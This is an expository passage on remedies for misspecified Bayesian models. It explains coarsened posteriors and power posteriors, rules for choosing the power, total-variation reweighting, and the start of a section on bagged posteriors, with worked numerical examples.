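# Coarsened posteriors, bagged posteriors and cut models as remedies for misspecified Bayesian models

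## How a Bayesian posterior fails when the model is wrong

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probabilities. The analyst starts from a model: a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ, any of which might have produced the data. A prior distribution gives each value of θ a probability before the data come in. The likelihood of a value is the probability that its distribution assigns to the observations. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of θ in the light of the data. For N independent observations x₁, …, x_N it has the form

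posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p_θ(x₁) × p_θ(x₂) × … × p_θ(x_N),

where p_θ is the probability density that belongs to θ.

Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the values of θ, so it can never shift any to a distribution that the analyst left out of the model family. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no value of θ reproduces the distribution that generated the data.

Taken strictly, that description fits nearly every model in use. Analysts sometimes know this and use the model anyway. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) gives the example of models whose full dependence structure would take too long to compute, so analysts keep only the dependence between pairs of observations. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) points out that analysts may not understand the process well enough to write down an adequate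 model, and that scientists often prefer a simple model they can interpret to a complicated one that fits. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) therefore uses a looser test, which counts a model as correct if the analyst is happy to act as if it were, much as people call a clock correct when its error is too small to matter for their purposes. This test is better suited to deciding whether to worry about misspecification, though the strict definition suits the mathematics.

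Coarsened, bagged and cut posteriors are three of the methods statisticians have proposed to reduce the harm from a wrong model. They serve different purposes, and understanding how they differ requires knowing what the ordinary posterior does when the true distribution is outside the model family.

### Where the posterior settles

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far the model distribution p_θ is from the true density p₀. It is the average of log(p₀(x)/p_θ(x)) over observations x drawn from p₀. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It grows large when p_θ gives very low density to observations that do occur, which will matter for outliers. The parameter value with the smallest divergence is called the pseudo-true parameter, usually written θ*.

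A short calculation shows why the posterior heads for θ*. Divide the likelihood by p₀(x₁) × … × p₀(x_N). This factor is the same for every θ, so the posterior does not change. What remains is a product of ratios p_θ(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ), which equals the exponential of minus the sum of the terms log(p₀(xᵢ)/p_θ(xᵢ)). By the law of large numbers that sum is close to N times its average, and its average is the KL divergence. The posterior weight of θ is therefore roughly

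prior(θ) × exp(−N × KL(p₀, p_θ)).

Leaving the prior aside, the odds between two values of θ are exp(N × d), where d is the difference between their divergences from the truth. If one value's divergence is smaller by 0.01, then after 1,000 observations the odds in its favour are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one. Those odds are the same whether the better value fits perfectly or terribly, because any misfit that the two values share cancels when Bayes' theorem rescales the product. So the posterior concentrates on the best member of the family at the usual speed, and we cannot tell from its narrowness whether that member fits well. Miller and Dunson start their paper from this point.

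Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a precise version that holds when every hypothesis is false and the observations depend on one another. Under his conditions, the posterior density at θ changes exponentially at a rate equal to the lowest divergence in the family minus the divergence of θ. He compares the process to natural selection, with hypotheses as the competing types and likelihood as their fitness. The fittest type present takes over the population, even if it is badly adapted. Shalizi credits the first results of this kind to Berk, who worked in the 1960s with independent data and fairly restrictive models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended them to models with infinitely many parameters.

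The posterior typically concentrates on θ*, but not always. Shalizi's conditions for convergence relate the prior to the process that generates the data, and he found no conditions on the prior alone that would guarantee it. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen studied a linear regression model that assumed constant noise when the noise actually varied between observations. According to Bochkina's summary, the posterior did not concentrate on θ* but moved toward the best approximation among mixtures of the model's distributions, which may lie outside the model. This problem arises when the model is not convex, meaning that it does not contain all mixtures of its own distributions. Many common models are not convex.

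### How wide the posterior is

When a smooth model is correct and there are many observations, the posterior is approximately normal by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It is centred at the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, and its variance approximately matches the variance of θ̂ across repeated data sets. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, is therefore also an approximate 95% confidence interval, which contains the true value in about 95% of repeated data sets.

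Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what survives when the model is wrong. The normal shape survives, and so does the centre. The match between the variances does not. Two quantities enter, both evaluated at θ*. The first, J, is the curvature of the KL divergence: how steeply the divergence rises as θ moves away from its best value. The second, I, is the variance of the score, which is the derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ for a single observation. With N observations,

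- the posterior variance is approximately J⁻¹/N;
- the variance of θ̂ across repeated data sets is approximately J⁻¹ I J⁻¹/N.

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich variance, since I sits between two copies of J⁻¹. It reduces to J⁻¹ when the model is correct, because I then equals J. I and J usually differ when the model is wrong, but the posterior is still only as wide as the spread the estimate would have if the model were correct. Bochkina adds that the sandwich variance is also the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator of θ* can achieve when the true model is unknown, so a narrower posterior does not indicate a more efficient method.

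Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem assumes a smooth model, a single closest point in the interior of the parameter space, a prior with positive density around that point, and a posterior that shrinks toward it at the rate 1/√N. Later work weakens these assumptions. Miller's *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) requires concentration but not at a particular rate. Brunel's *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the prior and likelihood are both log-concave. The two variances still differ under these weaker assumptions, because the difference is a property of the posterior and not of the proof.

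### A worked example

Suppose we model N = 100 observations as draws from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and put a flat prior on μ. The data really come from N(0, 25), which has standard deviation 5.

The KL divergence of the model from the truth works out as

½(μ² + 24 − log 25) ≈ 10.4 + μ²/2.

The divergence is smallest at μ = 0, so the pseudo-true parameter is the true mean, but the fit there is very poor. A divergence of 10.4 means that a typical observation has a density about 30,000 times lower under the best member of the family than under the true distribution. If the data had come from N(0, 1), the divergence would have been μ²/2, which is the same curve without the constant. The constant cancels when the posterior is normalised, so the posterior is exactly as narrow in both cases.

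The posterior is centred on the sample mean and has standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, but the sample mean varies from one data set to another with standard deviation 5/√100 = 0.5. (In the notation above, J = 1 and I = 25.) The 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 0.196. It contains the true mean, zero, only if the sample mean is within 0.196 of zero, which is 0.39 of the sample mean's actual standard deviation. For a normal variable, this happens about 30% of the time. An interval with 95% coverage would have to extend 0.98 to either side.

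*Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) plots the posteriors from six data sets drawn from this setup. Five of the six credible intervals missed the true mean, and many pairs of posteriors contradicted each other almost completely. Six draws are too few to estimate a coverage rate, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

More data would not help. With 10,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the estimate's actual standard deviation to 0.05, so the ratio is still five and coverage is still 30%. If the data instead had a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior would be twice as wide as it should be, and the interval would almost always contain the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the general form of this example to show that the coverage of a credible interval can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1,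 depending on the true variance. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2019) shows that with several parameters, a single posterior can be too narrow for some combinations of parameters and too wide for others.

### Wrong width, wrong location and contamination

In the example, the posterior converges on the right value and only its width is wrong. This is the mildest way for a posterior to fail, because the data contain the information needed to correct it. The 100 observations visibly spread far more than the model allows. In a model this small, it is sensible to make the variance a second parameter. But the example stands in for large models in which nobody can tell which assumption is wrong, and for those, statisticians have tried to correct the width directly. *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation* (2022) describes several attempts,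 including Müller's (2013) proposal to replace the model's likelihood with an artificial normal likelihood centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich variance as its variance. Müller showed that in large samples, estimates from the resulting posterior do better, on average over repeated data, than estimates from the ordinary posterior.

An interval of the correct width is of little use if it is in the wrong place. The pseudo-true parameter is the closest point in the family by one particular measure of distance, and it need not be the quantity the analyst wants. For example, the model might still be N(μ, 1) when 95% of the readings come from N(0, 1) and a faulty sensor produces the other 5%, which come from N(20, 1). The analyst wants the centre of the good readings, which is 0, but the pseudo-true parameter is the mean of all the readings, which is 1. With 10,000 observations,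 the standard 95% interval extends about 0.02 either side of a point near 1. The sandwich variance of a single observation is 20, which widens the interval to about 0.09 either side. The wider interval has the right width for the pseudo-true parameter, but it is still far from 0.

In the worked example, more data left the coverage unchanged, but here more data make things worse, because the interval shrinks around a point that does not move. A defect that makes no difference with a hundred observations can decide the answer with a million. Miller and Dunson observe that this problem used to go unnoticed in small data sets, which lacked the power to detect a slight departure from the model.

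Whether the location counts as wrong depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the analyst needs the average of all readings, including faulty ones, then 1 is the correct answer. Bochkina notes that in machine learning the target is often θ* by construction. Huggins and Miller regard any choice of pseudo-truth as somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on an unstated assumption about what the analysis is for.

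Nott and colleagues compared three posteriors for the same regression on a small real dataset. The data are counts of carrots with insect damage from a soil experiment with eight doses of insecticide, and one observation is an extreme outlier. The Q-posterior, a recent method that aims for correct coverage of the pseudo-true parameter, had the same centre as the standard posterior but thicker tails. The restricted-likelihood posterior, which replaces the raw counts with summary statistics that an outlier can barely move, had a slightly shifted peak and about the same spread as the standard posterior. Both methods are called robust, but the choice between them depends on whether the outlier belongs to the phenomenon being studied.

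The remaining failure occurs only in joint models with several parts, called modules. Each module has its own data and likelihood and shares parameters with other modules. For example, an instrument may have an unknown bias φ. One module consists of readings X of reference standards, with likelihood p(X | φ), and another consists of readings Y made in the field, with likelihood p(Y | φ, ζ), where ζ describes whatever the instrument measures there. In the ordinary posterior for the whole model, both X and Y affect the estimate of φ, and statisticians call the influence of Y feedback. Feedback helps if both modules are right, but if the field module is wrong, the estimate of φ shifts to absorb part of the misfit and becomes worse than the one the reference standards alone would have given.

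An example that Nott and colleagues take from Liu and colleagues (2009) shows how a wrong assumption in one part of a model can distort estimates in another. There are 100 groups with ten observations each, normally distributed around a group mean, and each group has its own variance. The scatter within the groups forms one module, and its model is correct. The other module consists of the group averages and the assumption that the 100 group means follow a normal distribution around zero. The simulation draws 99 of the means from such a distribution, with variance 2, and sets the first to 10, about seven standard deviations out. Under the model, an average near 10 is very improbable. A larger variance for the group means would make it less so, but the other 99 groups keep the estimate of that variance small. A larger variance within the first group would also make the average slightly less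 improbable, so the posterior for that variance moves upward. Over 100 simulated data sets, the ordinary posterior estimated the first group's internal spread less accurately than the within-group scatter alone did, because of the wrong assumption about the group means.

Unlike the faulty sensor, this contamination shifts a parameter that has a true value, and part of the data alone would have recovered that value. A wider posterior would not correct the shift. It helps to decide which data may inform which parameters, but to do that the analyst must know which module to distrust.

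Coarsening was designed for a posterior whose location is slightly wrong. Miller and Dunson had in mind data that depart a little from the model, so that a large sample leads to a firm but false conclusion, as when a mixture model keeps adding components as the data grow. Bagging addresses the posterior's width by restoring the between-data-set variation that the model misses. Cutting addresses contamination by keeping a suspect module's data from influencing the parameters it shares with a trusted one.

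## Coarsening a posterior by conditioning on approximate agreement

An ordinary posterior conditions on the event that the model produced exactly the observed data. If the model is wrong, that event did not happen. Miller and Dunson proposed conditioning on the weaker event that the model produced data close to the observed data, which could still have happened if the model is only slightly wrong. They call the resulting distribution a coarsened posterior.

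Their construction involves two data sets. The idealised data X₁, …, X_N are unobserved and come from the model at the parameter value θ_I that the analyst wants to learn. The observed data x₁, …, x_N are a perturbed version of them. Perhaps someone mistyped a few readings, laboratory conditions changed between runs, or the true distribution has a shape that the model only approximates. An analyst who understood the perturbation could add it to the model, but coarsening requires knowing only that it is small, meaning that a discrepancy d(X, x) between the two data sets is less than a radius R.

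Since analysts rarely know the radius R either, they give it a prior. Miller and Dunson use an exponential distribution with rate α, so R exceeds any value r with probability exp(−αr) and has mean 1/α. A large α means the analyst expects a small perturbation. The coarsened posterior is the distribution of θ given that d(X, x) < R, where the observed data x are fixed and the idealised data X and the radius R are unknown.

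### From a neighbourhood to a power

One could compute this posterior by simulation: draw θ from the prior, simulate a data set, and keep θ if the simulated data fall within a random radius of the real data. Approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods for models with intractable likelihoods, works in much the same way, but it is slow. Miller and Dunson found a faster method for the case where the discrepancy is the KL divergence.

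Take one value of θ and one idealised data set. The radius exceeds their discrepancy with probability exp(−α × d(X, x)). Averaging over all the data sets that the model could produce at θ gives the coarsened likelihood,

L(θ) = average of exp(−α × d(X, x)) over X drawn from p_θ.

With many observations, the idealised data have nearly the distribution p_θ and the observed data nearly the true distribution p₀, so the discrepancy is close to KL(p₀, p_θ). The coarsened posterior is then roughly

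prior(θ) × exp(−α × KL(p₀, p_θ)).

The ordinary posterior has the same form with N in place of α, and in large samples this is the only difference between the two. If the divergences of two parameter values differ by 0.01, the ordinary odds between them are 22,000 to one after 1,000 observations and keep growing with more data. With α = 100, the coarsened odds level off at e¹, or 2.7 to one.

The next step removes the unknown density p₀. The divergence is the average of log p₀(x) minus the average of log p_θ(x). The first term is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized, and there is no need to estimate p₀. The sample average of log p_θ(xᵢ) can approximate the second term. The likelihood then becomes the product of the terms p_θ(xᵢ), each raised to the power α/N.

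That formula fails when N is smaller than α, because the power then exceeds one and makes the posterior narrower than the ordinary one. Miller and Dunson prove that the coarsened posterior approaches the ordinary posterior as α grows with N fixed, so in small samples the power should be close to one.

To connect the two cases, they analysed data with finitely many possible values, such as coin tosses. In simulated data, the proportion of each value varies around the model's probability with a variance of order 1/N. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions is approximately quadratic, so exp(−α × d) has the shape of a normal curve with a variance of order 1/α. Averaging one normal curve over another adds their variances, which gives 1/N + 1/α. The likelihood is therefore as sharp as that of a sample of size 1/(1/N + 1/α), and dividing this by N gives the power

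ζ = α/(α + N) = 1/(1 + N/α).

(This ζ is unrelated to the ζ in the instrument example.) Using the formula for continuous data is the heuristic step. The proofs cover sample sizes much larger or much smaller than α. For sample sizes in between, the argument relies on normal approximations when the data take finitely many values, and on analogy in all other cases, including the regression and time-series models to which Miller and Dunson also apply the formula.

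A posterior whose likelihood is raised to a power between 0 and 1 is called a power posterior. This one is about as concentrated as an ordinary posterior from Nζ observations, a number that is always less than α. With α = 100, a sample of 100 counts as 50 observations and a sample of 10,000 counts as about 99.

Computing the power posterior is usually no harder than computing the standard posterior. With conjugate priors, where the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, it has a closed form. Otherwise the usual simulation methods apply, and they often run better because the power flattens the likelihood. Mixture models are an exception. The standard algorithm assigns each observation to a component, and the algebra behind that step no longer holds when the likelihood is raised to a power. For these models, Miller and Dunson use an approximation that keeps the ordinary assignment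 step and applies the power only when updating the components.

### A nearly fair coin

Miller and Dunson's simplest example is an experiment with two possible outcomes, run N times. The hypothesis is that the success probability is exactly ½, as for a fair coin. It has prior probability ½, and under the alternative the probability is uniform between 0 and 1. If x̄ is the observed proportion of heads, the posterior probability of fairness is

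1 / (1 + 2^m × B(1 + m x̄, 1 + m(1 − x̄))),

where B is the beta function. The ordinary posterior uses m = N, and the power approximation to the coarsened posterior uses m = Nζ.

Suppose the experimenters think that errors could shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02. Near ½, the KL divergence for a shift of ε is about 2ε². Setting the mean radius 1/α equal to 2ε² gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The formula then gives these probabilities that the coin is fair:

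| Tosses | Ordinary, 51% heads | Coarsened, 51% heads | Coarsened, 56% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

When 51% of tosses are heads, the ordinary and coarsened posteriors agree until the sample is large enough to distinguish 0.51 from 0.50. By 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about 5 in 10 million, while the coarsened one has hardly changed because coarsening gives those tosses the weight of 1,235. At 56% heads, the shift from 50% is three times the tolerance. The coarsened posterior then rejects fairness too, but less decisively, and its probability that the coin is fair levels off near 0.003 however many tosses follow.

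In this example Miller and Dunson could also compute the coarsened posterior exactly, because the number of heads has a known distribution under each hypothesis. Averaged over 1,000 simulated data sets, the exact and approximate curves were indistinguishable on a plot. This is good evidence that the approximation works for data with two possible outcomes, the case where its derivation is also soundest.

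The tolerance of 0.02 is a soft boundary. At 100,000 tosses, the coarsened probability of fairness falls below one half only at about 53.7% heads, partly because the radius is random and partly because the uniform alternative spreads its probability thinly. Coarsening also cannot distinguish a fair coin with recording errors from a coin whose true bias is 0.51. To detect a real effect of that size, an analyst must choose a smaller tolerance or find out where the errors come from.

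### Components, lags and predictors

Most of Miller and Dunson's experiments concern how complex a model should be, because slight misfit does the most damage there. In large samples, the log probability that a model with t parameters assigns to the data is roughly N times its best average log-likelihood, minus (t/2) log N. An extra parameter that improves the fit by g per observation therefore raises the log probability by Ng and lowers it by ½ log N. Misspecification nearly always leaves room for a small improvement, so with enough data the larger model has the higher log probability, however small g is. Coarsening replaces N by Nζ in both terms. With α = 250, an extra parameter has to improve the fit by about 0.011 per observation to be favored, no matter how large the sample is. With an ordinary posterior and 10,000 observations, an improvement of 0.0005 is enough.

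Miller and Dunson tested coarsening on Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as coming from several normally distributed groups. They simulated data from mixtures of two and four groups, randomly perturbing the densities so that no group was exactly normal. They then fitted models with up to 20 groups to data sets of 200 to 20,000 observations, five at each size, and counted the groups that held more than 2% of the data. Under the ordinary posterior, the number of groups grew with the sample size. The coarsened posterior, with α = 800 for the two-group data and 2,000 for the four-group data, kept strong support for the true number.

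The autoregression experiment involves a different sort of error. An autoregressive model of order k predicts each value of a series from the k values before it. The simulated series had order 4, with coefficients of ±¼ and noise of variance 1, plus a wave, ½ sin t, that the model could not represent. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary posterior concentrated on orders well above 4. In the 2015 version of the paper, Miller and Dunson varied α and found that the coarsened posterior put most of its probability on order 4 for every value from 100 to 1,200. The width of this range is reassuring, since no analyst could hope to pick α precisely.

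The same version tests variable selection, the choice of predictors for a linear regression. The true response was −1 + 4(x + x²/16) plus noise of variance 1, a slightly curved function of one of five strongly correlated predictors. A linear model can approximate the curve by giving small coefficients to irrelevant predictors. The test used α = 50 and ten simulated data sets at each of five sizes, up to 50,000 observations. The coarsened posterior kept to the two correct coefficients (the constant and one slope), while the ordinary posterior added more. At 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals for the constant and for two irrelevant predictors were far from the true values. All the coarsened intervals contained the true values, but the one for the real slope was considerably wider than necessary.

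Miller and Dunson also applied the method to birthweight, using 2,379 births and 71 possible predictors, where the correct set of predictors is unknown. The ordinary posterior included about ten coefficients. With α = 100, which corresponds to a tolerance of roughly 45 grams, typically only the baby's length remained. With α = 500, or about 20 grams, the model also included the mother's weight at delivery and, less certainly, the length of the pregnancy. Miller and Dunson doubt the ordinary posterior's additional predictors because an error of 10 grams in the model seems likely and would be enough to cause some of them to be included. Their doubt is reasonable, but the data do not settle whether those predictors belong in the model.

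Flow cytometry is a harder test, because experts had already grouped the data by hand. It measures several properties of each of thousands of cells, and biologists look for clusters that correspond to cell types. The clusters are not Gaussian, so a Gaussian mixture splits them. In one sample of 23,377 cells, an expert found three populations, while the ordinary posterior typically found 13 sizeable clusters. Miller and Dunson chose α = 200 using six samples and tested it on six others, scoring agreement with the expert on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coarsened posterior averaged 0.91, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary posterior. The lowest coarsened score, 0.67, rose to 0.94 when they raised α to 500 for that sample, so a single α did not suit all six test samples, although they came from the same study.

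Gorsky, Chan and Ma (2020) later extended the method in *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses*. They replaced the normal clusters with skewed ones and let each cluster's position vary between samples to allow for differences in instruments and reagents. This reduced the misfit, but they still coarsened the model because real clusters had heavier tails than it allowed, and the huge number of cells made the results sensitive to that difference. They applied the coarsened model to flow cytometry data with six dimensions and to a related kind of data with 19.

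### Choosing α

The most direct method starts from the size of error that the analyst would tolerate. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²). Setting the mean radius 1/α equal to this gives

α ≈ 2σ²/δ².

For a fair coin, σ² = ¼ and the formula reduces to the 1/(2ε²) used above. In the simulated regression, δ = 0.2 and σ = 1 gave α = 50, though Miller and Dunson admit they picked δ "by cheating and using our knowledge of the truth". Equivalently, one can set α to the number of observations needed to detect the perturbation.

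This rule does not account for the effects that the analyst hopes to find. The wave in the autoregression has a mean square of 1/8, so the formula with σ² = 1 would give α = 16. Sixteen observations are too few to detect lags with coefficients of ¼, and the coarsened posterior would probably have concentrated on an order below 4. The values of α that worked began at 100. Miller and Dunson did not use the formula in this example, and the gap between 16 and 100 suggests treating the formula's result as a starting point.

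An analyst can avoid committing to one value of α by computing the posterior for a range of values, plotting the results and looking for conclusions that persist. For the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster, values of α between about 100 and 500 gave groups that matched the three or four visible in a histogram, while the ordinary posterior split those groups into many small components. The birthweight analysis also uses a range of α, and its results can be read as a list of predictors ordered by how much precision is needed to justify them.

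In 2015 Miller and Dunson wanted a way to infer α from the data. In the version published in 2019 they propose one, which they call a calibration curve. For each α, the analyst computes the average log-likelihood under the coarsened posterior, which measures fit, and the average complexity, such as the number of groups or lags, then plots fit against complexity. If the curve climbs steeply and then bends, the analyst picks α at the bend, where further improvements in fit begin to require much more complexity. With a million tosses and 51% heads, the bend came near α = 2,500, and values from about 1,200 to 4,000 were close to it. In the autoregression it came near 250. With 75% heads there was no bend, and the analyst would use the ordinary posterior, since a perturbation that large is implausible.

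The curve requires a measure of complexity, so it helps little when the model has a fixed number of parameters and only their values are in doubt. Its bend also depends on the prior, which determines what counts as a small departure. Miller and Dunson mention estimating the discrepancy directly by comparing the data with simulations from the fitted model, but for continuous data this requires the density estimate that the power posterior avoids.

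Where labelled examples exist, as in flow cytometry, the analyst can choose the α that performs best on them. Where they don't, the analyst can use simulations instead. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, a study of bacterial lineages, used a power posterior with α = 500 because simulations indicated that this was the largest value that still had a modest regularising effect. Its formula uses the number of lineages as the sample size, not the number of individual measurements within them, so anyone who borrows a value of α needs to check which unit the sample size refers to.

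### Other rules for the power

Many statisticians had already used powers of the likelihood, and they often call the power a learning rate because it governs how fast the posterior responds to data. They usually keep it constant, whereas the coarsening power shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, explain that giving the power a prior and learning it along with θ has no justification. Miller and Dunson make the related point that a likelihood raised to a power is not a probability distribution over data, so one cannot use the data to compare powers in the usual way. Analysts need an external criterion for choosing the power, and the candidate criteria lead to very different answers.

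SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012 and later applied with van Ommen to repair the regression failure described earlier, chooses the power by scoring sequential predictions. For each candidate power, it draws parameter values from the power posterior based on the first i observations and measures how badly each value on its own predicts observation i + 1. It then selects the power with the smallest total loss. In that regression, the posterior moved toward a mixture that predicted well although its individual members did not, and SafeBayes gives such a mixture no credit because it scores each value separately.

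Other rules target the width of the posterior. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) adds one tuning parameter that controls the spread and sets it so that credible regions have their stated coverage. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, other proposals match the posterior's variance to the sandwich variance or choose the power that best predicts held-out data.

The example from the previous section, with 100 observations of variance 25 and a model that assumes variance 1, shows how much these goals differ. With power η, the posterior is centred on the sample mean with variance 1/(100η).

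| Rule | Power η | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1 | 0.196 |
| SafeBayes | 1 | 0.196 |
| Match the sandwich variance | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Best density for new observations | 0.0004 | 9.6 |

SafeBayes leaves the interval too narrow because the power does not move the centre of the posterior here. A lower power only scatters the drawn values and raises their loss, so SafeBayes selects the largest power considered, which is 1. Matching the sandwich variance gives the right width. The last rule chooses the power that gives the best predictive distribution. That distribution is normal with variance 1 + 1/(100η), so matching the data variance of 25 requires 1/(100η) = 24. This makes up for the noise missing from the model by widening the posterior for μ, which gives excellent predictions but makes the interval for μ about ten times too wide.

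The calibrated power in the table is 0.04 at every sample size. To match it, the coarsening formula would need an α of about 4 at N = 100 and about 417 at N = 10,000. A fixed α therefore cannot give correct coverage of the pseudo-true parameter across sample sizes, and Miller and Dunson did not design it to. They leave coverage guarantees under perturbation as an open problem.

Lee and colleagues treat estimation and prediction as separate tasks. They split the data into a training set and a calibration set, and put a distribution on the power according to how well the resulting posterior does on the calibration data. For prediction, they score each calibration point separately. For estimation, they score all the points jointly, which in the limit favors a posterior with high density at the pseudo-true parameter. If the sample mean in the example were off by 0.5, the estimation score would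 give a power of 0.04, which agrees with the sandwich variance. On simulated test data, the posteriors chosen this way outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference.

The power often matters much less for prediction than for the width of an interval. Lee and colleagues report a 2025 result by McLatchie and colleagues that, as the training data grow, predictions from a power posterior with a bounded power approach those of the maximum likelihood estimate, so predictive performance hardly depends on the power. In the example with 10,000 observations, the predictive variance is 1.0001 at power 1 and 1.0025 at power 0.04, while the interval for μ is five times wider at the lower power. Held-out prediction is therefore a poor guide for choosing the power when the training set is large. Lee and colleagues instead study a fixed training set with growing calibration data, where the power can still make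 a difference. A coarsened posterior with fixed α also behaves differently, because its power keeps falling as the data grow and it never concentrates on a single parameter value. With α = 4, the predictive variance stays near 1.25.

*On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* gives a more general argument for some tempering. It compares power posteriors with the posterior that a correct model would have given, and shows that if there is a small chance that the model is wrong, the power that minimises the KL divergence between the two is strictly below one. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* cites this result to support tempering a model of an unknown number of mutation patterns in cancer genomes. However, the best power depends on how likely and how severe the error is, so choosing α remains a problem.

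### Where the power posterior falls short

Raising a likelihood to a power does not change where it peaks, so with a weak prior, the power posterior has nearly the same centre as the ordinary one, close to the pseudo-true parameter. Miller and Dunson say that the two posteriors have very similar bias at a given level of model complexity. The improvements in the posterior's location come from choosing a simpler model.

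In the regression example, the true constant is −1, but the best linear fit has a constant of −0.75 because the predictors have mean zero and the curved term adds 0.25 to the average response. Coarsening does not correct this error. With α = 50 and unit noise, the standard deviation of the constant is about 0.14, and the 95% interval reaches −1 because it extends 0.28 on either side of the estimate.

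That works for a small shift. In the faulty-sensor example, where 5% of the readings lie near 20 and the rest near 0, the power posterior is centred near 1 with standard deviation close to 1/√α. Its 95% interval includes 0 only if α is below 4, which gives 10,000 readings less weight than four would normally have. Setting 1/α to the actual divergence is worse. The KL divergence of N(0, 1) from the true distribution is about 9.8, because the model gives almost no density to readings near 20. This makes α ≈ 0.1 and the interval about ±6, which leaves the analyst with almost no information.

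Even when the perturbation is as small as expected, the coarsened posterior stops narrowing once N is well above α. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate, because no amount of perturbed data can reveal the idealised distribution exactly. If the model is right, however, coarsening discards information, and if α is too low, the posterior will be too wide and favour models that are too simple. A more cautious prior cannot replace coarsening, because the influence of any fixed prior fades as the sample grows, while the error in the likelihood remains.

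Updating a coarsened posterior one batch at a time also gives a different result from coarsening once on the pooled data. With α = 1,000, a batch of 1,000 observations counts as 500. Two such batches count as 1,000 if processed in turn, but as 667 if pooled. An analyst who receives data in instalments has to return to the full data set and recompute the power on the likelihood each time.

A single α downweights every observation and every part of the model equally. Miller and Dunson suggest coarsening different parts of the likelihood by different amounts. Methods described below apply this idea by tempering only one module.

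### Closeness in total variation

The problem with the faulty sensor comes more from the choice of distance than from coarsening itself. Miller and Dunson chose KL divergence because it suits slight changes in the shape of a distribution and leads to the power formula, but they recommend other distances for outliers. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For the faulty sensor, the total variation distance between N(0, 1) and the true distribution is 0.05, the share of bad readings, and it would still be 0.05 if the bad readings were near 2,000.

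Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, built a practical method on this distance. The analyst chooses a tolerance ε, and the method may alter the distribution of the data by up to ε in total variation before assessing how well the model fits. For each θ it finds

I(θ) = the smallest KL(Q, p_θ) over all distributions Q within ε of the data.

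This equals zero exactly when p_θ is itself within ε of the true distribution. When ε = 0, the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

The computation alternates between two steps. The first holds θ fixed and weights the observations so that the weighted data agree as well as possible with p_θ while staying within ε of the original data. The second holds the weights fixed and re-estimates θ by maximising the weighted likelihood, in which each p_θ(xᵢ) is raised to its own power wᵢ. An observation that the model cannot explain can therefore lose nearly all its weight while the others keep theirs, unlike in a power posterior, where every observation has the same power. The problem is not convex, so the procedure may not reach the global optimum.

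In the faulty-sensor example with ε = 0.05, I(μ) is zero only at μ = 0, the centre of the good readings. Dewaskar and colleagues illustrated the method on 1,000 observations from two narrow normal groups centred at −2.5 and 2.5. They replaced 5% of the data with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. These values distorted the maximum likelihood fit, and reweighting with ε = 0.05 greatly reduced the distortion.

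The link to coarsening comes from the theory of large deviations, which concerns the probabilities of very unlikely events. The probability that N draws from p_θ land within ε of the observed distribution is roughly exp(−N × I(θ)). That probability is the coarsened likelihood for a fixed radius ε, so the approximation avoids an integral over every possible data set. As N grows, the posterior weight of parameter values whose distributions lie further than ε from the truth falls to zero, and those within ε keep the relative weights that the prior gave them. The data provide no basis for choosing among the remaining values, so Dewaskar and colleagues aim to recover any one of them, arguing that for small ε the differences between them rarely matter.

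This method moves the estimate, which a common power cannot do, but it assumes that the observations that fit worst are the ones to discount. If the readings near 20 came from a rare condition that the analyst wanted to study, reweighting would remove the evidence for it. ε limits how much data the method can discount, and the model determines which observations it discounts.

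## Bagging a posterior by averaging over resampled data

In the N(0, 25) example, the posterior was too narrow because the model assumed a variance of 1. The bootstrap, which dates from 1979, instead uses the observations themselves to estimate how much the sample mean varies. It imitates collecting new data sets by drawing observations at random from the existing one, with replacement, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, runs a procedure on many of these resampled data sets and averages the results. When the procedure is Bayesian inference, the average is the bagged posterior, or BayesBag.

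To compute it, the analyst

1. draws M observations with replacement from the original N;
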